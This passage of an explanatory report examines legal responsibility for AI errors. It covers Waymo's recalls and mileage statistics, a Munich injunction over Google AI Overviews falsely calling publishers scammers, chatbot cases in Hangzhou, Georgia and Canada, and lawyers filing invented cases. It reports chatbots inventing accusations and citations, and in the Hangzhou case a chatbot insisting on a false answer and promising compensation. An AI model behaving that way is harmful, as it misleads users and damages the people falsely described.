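In the United States, the company largely decides for itself whether to accept the residual risk. No federal agency approves the driving software before release. NHTSA looks for patterns of dangerous behaviour afterwards and can demand a recall, and states such as California can withdraw permission to drive. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee decides on urgent fixes and restrictions, and the Safety Board decides on recalls. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level.

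### How many miles are enough

A maker that wants to show that serious errors are rare can count them in use. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the maker needs enough trials to make a clean record unlikely if the rate were as high as *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

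The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. For example, to show that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 encounters without a violation.

Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on US roads in 2024. If each mile is a trial, *p* is 0.000000012, and the test needs 3/*p*, or 250 million miles, without a death. Any death during the test increases the distance needed, and so does aiming for a lower death rate.

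| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below the US average | Miles needed to show less than half the US average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 500 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 790 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 1,050 million |

At two million miles a week, Waymo's total would have grown from 100 million miles in July 2025 to about 240 million by early December 2026. The actual total is probably higher, because the number of vehicles covered by its recalls rose by nearly half between December 2025 and November 2026. So Waymo has driven roughly the distance at which a record without deaths would begin to be evidence of safety.

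Such a record would still need careful reading. Someone has to decide whether to count a death when a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi. The national average also covers rural roads, old cars and bad weather, while Waymo chooses where and in what conditions its cars drive. And the record is useful evidence only about situations the cars have met, so a fleet that drove 20 million miles during the summer school break could tell us little about how it handles school buses.

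For more common events, evidence builds up quickly. If human drivers had a certain type of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one would be enough evidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than two weeks. This is one reason comparisons of injury crashes are more informative than comparisons of deaths.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

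The formula assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo changes its software regularly, so its total mileage is spread over many versions.

The release that caused the trouble with school buses was in wide use from mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. The fleet drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks. Even with no deaths, that distance could show only that the death rate was below 3 in 14 million miles, or about 21 per 100 million, which is about 18 times the US average. No release is in use long enough for its own miles to show that its death rate is as low as that of human drivers.

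Engineers can reuse some evidence from earlier versions. If an update only changes how a car parks, earlier miles remain good evidence about how it behaves on a freeway. Engineers can also run the new version through recorded and simulated scenarios before release. But they have to argue that the old evidence still applies, and the school bus case shows how such an argument can fail. The developers changed the predictions about other road users, and this made an existing feature dangerous in a way that had not shown up in more than 100 million earlier miles.

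A maker that never updated its software would have clearer statistics, but its cars would keep every known error, and the roads would change anyway. Waymo corrected the priority rule less than two months after the first known violation. Waiting for stronger statistical evidence about the correction would have left the faulty version on the road longer.

### Later recalls and closed freeways

Waymo has had several more recalls since the one over school buses. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the construction-zone recall as the sixth, and two more followed in November 2026. The table shows six of Waymo's recalls, including an earlier one over collisions with gates, which NHTSA recorded in 2025.

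| Filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Could hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Software update and changes in operation |
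| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | Did not always stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update |

The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April involving one empty car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but wrongly drove on at a lower speed. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

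This remedy restricts the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the maker has designed a car to drive. It is similar to a chatbot declining a type of question. The company gives up some trips that would have gone well to avoid a few that would not. Koopman and Widen add that the car needs a safe way to respond when conditions change during a trip. Weather forecasts and maps can keep a car out of an area that usually floods, but they don't help if a pipe bursts in front of the car.

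The construction-zone recall involved 13 cases of cars entering closed areas. In Phoenix, six drove past ramp-closure signs, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo found that the cars prioritised avoiding other freeway dangers too highly, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The wrong priority is an insufficiency of specification, and the failure to recognise the zone is a performance insufficiency. In June, Waymo updated the software to address both, made the cars slow down where they detected possible roadworks, and resumed freeway trips.

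The cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also reports that one car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the incidents in construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

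The other November recall did follow a collision. A Waymo car was obeying a police officer directing traffic when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

Temporary roadworks and hand signals are hard for a learned system because they override the normal meaning of lanes and traffic lights, and because no two sites look quite the same. An update can make a car better at the cases engineers have seen, but the next site may still differ in a way that matters. This makes it hard to say how many of these errors are unavoidable. Waymo has ruled out the ones on freeways since November 2026 by keeping its cars off freeways, which makes trips slower and loses the company business.

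### Waymo's crash record and its critics

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. In December 2025, the company said they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). If the first figure is right, human drivers would have 20 serious crashes for every one that Waymo's cars have over the same distance. A difference that large would prevent many injuries, and small flaws in the comparison would not cancel it out.

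The main criticism concerns which human drivers are used for comparison, and Koopman and Widen consider a comparable baseline difficult to establish. A robotaxi that avoids floods and freeways should be compared with people who drive on the same streets in the same weather, rather than with all drivers. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable. Even with a comparable baseline, an average doesn't show whether a car drove carefully enough in a particular case. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. A careful driver slows down in such a place because children may be hidden from view. The company reported that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

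Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. None of the school bus citations in Waymo's recall involved a collision, and neither did the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026. Recalls are meant to catch such behaviour before someone is hurt. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically weighed a specific defect against a vehicle's overall safety record.

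Their last objection is about who bears the remaining risk. Of the 74 incidents San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Robotaxis could also draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than human-driven cars. Even if robotaxis were safer than human drivers, they could increase the number of people hurt if enough of their passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

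## Google's false summaries in Munich: who answers for a wrong statement

On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two publishers. The statements came from AI Overviews, the answers that a language model writes and Google displays above its list of links. The court held Google responsible without asking whether the company had been careless. Courts in China and the United States did consider carelessness in cases about similar errors, and the AI companies won.

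### What the overviews claimed

One publisher is a Munich company with 12 publishing brands and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), someone searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") on 20 January 2026. Google's autocomplete suggests that word to people who type the shop's name.

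The overview began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices", misspelling GeraMond. It claimed that the firm lured people into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded more money after they had paid, ignored letters and often changed its name. A search six days later produced a different text, which also accused the firm of sending bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that customers could not remember.

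Both texts cited an article that did not mention the publishers, in which a law firm warned about a different company. According to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, that company is suspected of illegal practices. The court did not examine how the system confused the two companies, but their names are similar, and the word "scam" probably steered the search towards pages about scams. This hallucination differs from an invented birthday, where the model lacks the fact, because here the model had a source but applied it to the wrong company.

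Google submitted reviews in which the publishers' customers complained about unfriendly service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court replied that none of these customers described subscribing unknowingly, and that review sites do not check whether reviews are true.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews correctly included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

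### The order and its penalties

The court issued an interim injunction, a fast order for urgent cases that is based on credible evidence rather than full proof. The injunction forbids Google to repeat eight statements about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for Google's managers. The publishers had not asked for compensation in these proceedings. Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

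Most of the banned statements were factual claims that damage a reputation, so Google had to show that they were true, and it could not. The court treated the opening sentence about dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one rested on a nonexistent connection between the firms. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express any person's belief.

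The publishers lost on two statements. One was that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough, so the publishers would have had to disprove it themselves. The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found that neither overview said this, which is puzzling because the official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces an overview that ends by warning readers dealing with the shop to beware of "a known scheme", which it describes in almost those words.

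### Why the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements

German law distinguishes between people who infringe someone's rights directly and those who only contribute to an infringement. A direct infringer has to stop, and LG München I notes that this does not depend on fault. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine showing links to other people's pages is only a contributor and has to act only after someone points out an obvious infringement. Google relied on this rule, so the outcome depended on whose statements the overviews were.

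The court found that the statements in the overviews were Google's own, partly because of their form. A list of search results shows links and short extracts, but the overviews contained a "Yes" in answer to the question, material arranged under headings that none of the sources used, and advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court gave more weight to the fact that none of the linked sources contained the central claims. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or reported name changes between them, so Google could not have been passing on a third party's statement.

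The last ground was that if Google had to act only on obvious infringements, nobody would have to remove a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. A person harmed by a falsehood on a website can sue the website, but the publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article was about someone else.

These grounds are strongest when the system invents something. If an overview faithfully repeats a false article, the victim can still sue the article's author, and only the argument about form applies in full. But the court partly covered such cases too, holding that Google had adopted even the claims that might have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them.

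The court also said that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to overviews. The 2018 ruling protects search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, and because they cannot investigate who wrote billions of pages. The Munich court said that people can find their way around the internet without overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites without contacting anyone.

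Software can do part of that comparison, as the automatic judge in Fan and colleagues' hallucination test did. Such a check would miss some errors and reject some correct answers, but it would have had a good chance of catching this false summary, since the cited article never mentioned the publishers.

### "Users know that AI makes mistakes"

Google argued at the hearing that sensible users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check an overview by following its links. The court accepted that this might be true but said it did not remove liability. German press law already protects people against misleading headlines, because many readers see only the front page. A headline that makes a complete claim can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it.

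The overviews also made complete claims, and the court found no indication in them that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link. The court based its view of the typical user on precedent and cited no survey of how people read overviews.

The court granted the injunction partly because the system might make further errors. Google argued that there was no risk of repetition, because machine learning had revised the text and it no longer appeared. The court replied that, given the algorithms, nobody could reliably rule out the text's return, and that Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if it reappeared.

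The judgment requires Google to stop making the false statements even if it was not at fault, but it does not make Google pay for every future error. German courts fine a company for breaking an injunction only if it was at fault, and compensation for an infringement of this kind generally requires intent or negligence.

The court also left open whether a provider has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search engines than the question of authorship. If other courts follow it, a provider that receives a complaint will have to compare the text with its sources even when the infringement is not obvious.

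### The appeal and other German rulings

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026). It said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* points out that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google also told the press that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate. That may be true, but it doesn't help a company that an inaccurate overview describes as a scam. No appeal ruling had become public by early December 2026.

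Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to overviews and chatbot answers that named cheap imitations of its brands. The company lost because European trademark law applies only to someone who uses a brand in their own commercial communication, and the court held that Google merely provided the technical means for presenting other people's content. The court also said that a reasonably attentive user recognises the texts as a new format for search results and that Google need not distance itself from them (quoted in Beckmann, 2026, *LG Berlin II*).

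The outcomes are compatible, because the perfume company complained about the use of its brands, while the publishers complained about false claims. But the courts disagree about what readers think they are reading. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, this matters because once a court regards an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text itself.

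Other German rulings are closer to Munich's. According to the advertising news site PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* also cites a Hamburg decision from the same month on a claim invented by a chatbot, and a May 2026 ruling from Hamm that will let the Federal Court of Justice consider the issue. The Munich case cannot reach that court in its present form because German law does not allow such an appeal in interim proceedings.

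### Hangzhou: a promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university while helping with a sibling's application. The chatbot gave false information about a campus and insisted on it when Liang objected. City News Service quotes its reply: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It also advised Liang to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, and admitted the mistake only after being given the official admissions documents. Liang sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan.

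The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's words did not bind the company either. The court also treated the chatbot's answers as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove both fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone.

To decide whether the developer was at fault, the court asked whether it had fulfilled two duties, which 浙江法治报's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), an article in a Chinese legal newspaper, describes:

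- It had to display prominent warnings so that the public would understand the system's limits.
- It had to use the technical measures customary in the industry to make answers more accurate and reliable.

The developer had done both, and Liang had suffered no damage. Neither side appealed. The court also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

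The court judged this developer by its efforts rather than by whether every answer was right, so it helped the developer that errors are inevitable. But a company can meet this standard by doing what everyone else does, even if the whole industry does too little.

The complainants in the two cases were also in different positions. Liang had chosen to use the chatbot and could read its warnings. The Munich publishers could be harmed by Google's overviews without using them, and a warning protects the subject of a false statement only if readers take it seriously.

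### Walters v. OpenAI: a falsehood that its reader did not believe

Mark Walters, an American radio host, was also the subject of a false statement. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights organisation. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. When he gave it a link instead, it first responded that it could not open links, then invented a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it.

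Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl did not in fact believe the accusation.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI fell short of what a reasonable company would do, while OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and there was no evidence of that.
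- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make a company liable for every error merely for offering the system. OpenAI's warnings about errors also helped its defense, because they made the false statement less believable.

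The judgment protects AI companies less than this might suggest. Had Riehl believed the story and repeated it to an employer who then dismissed Walters, the court's grounds on meaning and damage would have been much weaker. A private person would not have needed to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Google's overview appeared to anyone who searched for the shop with the suggested word, and those readers had not been through the kind of exchange that made Riehl cautious.

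### Air Canada: a business and its own chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual rule, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada denied him the refund.

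In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

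The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, so it applied a test of reasonable care. Air Canada failed the test because it gave no evidence of what it had done to keep the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to think that one part of its website is more reliable than another. The fact that errors are inevitable did not excuse it either, because it could have looked up its own fare rules.

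The Hamm court came to a similar conclusion about a medical practice whose chatbot misled consumers. It rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper. The commentary describes the German and Canadian decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

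Moffatt and Liang both relied on a chatbot that was wrong, but Moffatt spent money because of the error. He also had good reason to trust an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares, while Liang used a general-purpose chatbot whose developer did not run the university.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

When a user passes on a false statement, courts ask what the user should have checked. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, two New York lawyers filed a document citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

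Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it listed well over 500, with several new ones arriving each day. The decisions come from many countries, and a large share involve people who represented themselves. The list understates the problem because it includes only cases that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

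Penalties range from a warning to the loss of a case:

- Fines of a few thousand dollars are common in the United States, but some are much higher. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer 10,000 dollars because 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in a brief were invented. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the inventions.
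- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three of them and removed them from the case.
- In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and warned that serious cases could amount to contempt of court or even a crime.

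Lawyers had a duty to verify what they file before AI existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document confirms that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The inevitable mistakes of language models are a reason to check their output and don't excuse a lawyer who fails to, since looking up a case takes minutes. *Responsibility for Errors of Generative AI in Legal Practice* (Shamov, 2025) treats such failures as a matter of professional ethics.

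Google's argument that users should check the sources therefore applies well to lawyers, who have the training, the databases and a duty to the court, but less well to someone deciding whether to order a magazine.

### The duty of accuracy in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase false data. People can also demand a correction. These rules protect only living people. They seem to suit individuals harmed by hallucinations, but the Munich publishers could not use them because they are companies.

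The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers but could not correct the date. Blocking would also have suppressed true information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

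That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT now searches the web for such questions and no longer gives that answer, but noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model.

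In May 2024, a task force of European data-protection authorities said that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle, because people are likely to take answers about individuals as true. The task force did not decide any complaint. The complaint procedure is also slow. The first complaint from noyb was still open after 11 months, while the Munich publishers had their injunction about four months after the first overview.

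It is also unclear what the accuracy principle requires of a company that runs a language model. A company can correct a date in a database by changing one entry, but a model has no such entry and may give the right date to one user and a wrong one to the next. If "every reasonable step" means whatever is possible with current technology, the principle comes close to a test of reasonable care. If it means that a company must not offer a system it cannot correct, the principle could rule out most general chatbots that answer questions about people.

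### Strict responsibility or reasonable care

Under strict responsibility, a company is responsible for a wrong statement however careful it was, whereas a test of care makes it responsible only if it did less than it reasonably should have. Both rules may lead companies to take the same precautions, but they differ in who bears the losses from errors that still occur.

Suppose a search engine's summaries contain 100 damaging false statements a year, each costing its victim €5,000 (all figures are invented). The company can have software compare every summary with its sources, and can also pay people to review summaries about named firms.

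| Precautions | Yearly cost to the company | False statements left | Remaining harm | Cost and harm together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Software check | €200,000 | 20 | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Software check and human review | €500,000 | 10 | €50,000 | €550,000 |

A company that has to compensate every victim will choose the software check, because its total of €300,000 is the lowest. Under the test of care, the company will also choose the software check if courts regard it as reasonable care, because it then avoids liability. The 20 remaining victims, however, bear the €100,000 loss themselves.

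The choice of rule can also determine whether the company offers the feature at all. If the feature earns €250,000 a year before these costs, the company will keep it under the test of care, at a profit of €50,000, and withdraw it under strict responsibility. Withdrawing it would be a mistake if it also saved users a million euros' worth of time, though not if it were worth no more than it earns. The risk of losing such a valuable feature is the best version of the Hangzhou court's concern about innovation. Google made a similar argument in Munich, that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that the company had not backed it up.

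Grünecker also objects that strict responsibility may lead providers to suppress too much to be safe. A search engine that never summarised criticism of a company would avoid cases like the one in Munich, but it would also hide warnings about real scams.

The main weakness of a test of care is that the victim has to prove what a reasonable company would have done, while only the company knows which checks it ran, what they cost and what it had learned from earlier complaints. Walters lost partly for lack of such evidence. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a compromise for China, in which courts would presume that a company handling personal data was at fault unless it proves otherwise, and apply the ordinary test of fault in other cases.

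The case for strict responsibility is strongest when the victim only wants the company to stop. Only the company can stop the statement, the victim never agreed to the risk, and removing one false accusation takes little effort. Requiring proof of carelessness would leave a known falsehood online as long as the company could show that it had tried to prevent it. The Munich judgment applies strict responsibility only to demands to stop, so it conflicts less with the Hangzhou and Georgia decisions, which were both about money, than the headlines suggest.

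For compensation, a test of care is easier to defend, provided that it is demanding. It should cover whether the company checked the statement against its sources, how it handled complaints, and how much readers were likely to rely on the answer. Google would have had difficulty passing such a test after 2 February, because by then it had received a specific complaint and its system kept making similar claims. Whether it would have passed before that date is less clear, because that depends on how well an automatic check would have worked and how many correct summaries the check would have blocked.

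Neither rule helps victims who never learn of the statement. Google's system writes a new overview for each search, so a firm that looks itself up may see a harmless one while a customer sees an accusation.

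## European product law: when a wrong output makes a product defective

If a wrong output injures someone in the European Union, the manufacturer may have to pay compensation even if it was careful and its program contains no bug. European countries have applied this kind of liability to ordinary goods since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly covers software that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, which the EU corrected in May 2026). The Munich and Hangzhou decisions about false statements rested on other laws, and the directive leaves such laws in place.

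### Software as a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and whether or not they pay for it. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. If that company is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the system's importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. People who share open-source software without a commercial purpose are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

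Information is not a product under European product law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

It is unclear how the law would treat a chatbot that gave the same advice. The European Union counts AI systems as software but excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, according to the recitals, the explanations that precede a directive's articles. A chatbot's answer is text, like the newspaper column, but it is also what the software does when it runs.

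Products that were already on the market stay under the old rules. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from an update or from the system's own continued learning. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates or increases a hazard. A chatbot from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update.

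### The safety that people may expect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts judge expectations by what the public at large may expect, not by what the injured person hoped for. A system can be defective even if it works as designed. A self-driving car that passes stopped school buses because of a badly ranked priority can be as defective as one with a coding mistake.

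The test for a defect concerns safety, not usefulness, so a wrong output alone does not make a product defective. A translation program may be defective if it turns "once a day" into "once an hour" on a medicine label, but not if it only translates a poem badly.

Courts have to consider all the circumstances. The directive lists some, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and misuse, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any recall. For a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, any failure to do so also counts.

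A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice such as "This system may make mistakes" might influence what people expect, but it does not protect the company the way OpenAI's warnings did in the Walters case. The company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use either.

Releasing a better product or a new version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so manufacturers can issue safety updates without admitting a defect. A court must consider a recall as evidence, but a recall does not create a presumption of a defect.

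Courts may also find a product defective without examining it individually if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This follows a 2015 judgment of the Court of Justice about pacemakers that were much more likely to fail than normal. The rule could matter a great deal for software, because all copies of a version are identical.

### Systems that change after sale

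A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. A software company usually cannot, because the product remains within its control as long as the company can supply updates. During that time, the company is liable for defects caused by an update, continued learning, or the lack of an update needed for safety. If the user neglects to install a safety update, a court may reduce the compensation.

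A court must also consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the behaviour. OpenAI's goblins spread before release, so this was not continued learning in this sense, but the ordinary test of defect would apply to a dangerous habit that arose in the same way.

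### Who has to prove what

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. When the product is an AI system, this would often be impossible if the manufacturer withheld all the test results, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

First, a person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith's guide for companies, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), points out that this is a significant change in countries where parties have traditionally had little access to each other's documents.

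Second, the court presumes certain facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
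- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they cannot prove is at least likely.

The last presumption fits AI cases best. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the system works or why it is hard to understand. But the directive does not define "likely", so courts in different countries may require different amounts of evidence.

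### Damage that the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even in part. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for damage they suffer. The old rules made people bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this threshold disappears.

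Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, so many of the wrong outputs that have reached courts fall outside it. Jake Moffatt lost only money through Air Canada's chatbot, and a false accusation damages a reputation. In a newer example, from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that. However, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone.

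The hospital algorithm that predicted cost is harder to classify. Unequal treatment alone would not be enough for a claim in Europe, but a patient whose illness got worse because they missed out on extra care as a result of the algorithm's output would have suffered an injury. They would still have to show that the extra care would probably have prevented the decline.

### The defence that nobody could have known

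A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, so a published study that it never read could defeat the defence.

The 1985 rules considered what was known at the time of sale, whereas the new defence also refers to the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. The article joins the two with "or", which might let a company choose the earlier date, but the recital mentions only the period of control. Under the recital's wording, a company that sold a product in 2028 and is still updating it when researchers discover a dangerous flaw in 2030 cannot rely on what people knew in 2028.

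AI developers often know how frequently a system fails without knowing when it will fail next. Two older judgments on similar wording suggest that being unable to predict a particular failure is not enough for the defence. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a reusable mineral-water bottle that had burst because of a hairline crack. The producer argued that no available method could reliably find such cracks. The court rejected the defence because producers knew that bottles could burst, even if they could not tell which ones would.

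In 2001 the High Court in London reached the same result for patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period when these patients were infected, they had no test for it. The court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, however hard it is to find the dangerous item.

By this reasoning, a declared error rate defeats the defence for the errors it describes, because the declaration shows that the danger was known. Mathematical proofs that a type of model must make some errors would not help the company either. They might show that the errors were unavoidable, but the defence requires that the company could not have discovered them.

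The defence could still apply to a kind of failure that no test known at the time would have revealed. This would be rare for software, because developers can usually run a finished model on as many new inputs as they like. The directive does not mention the cost of such tests.

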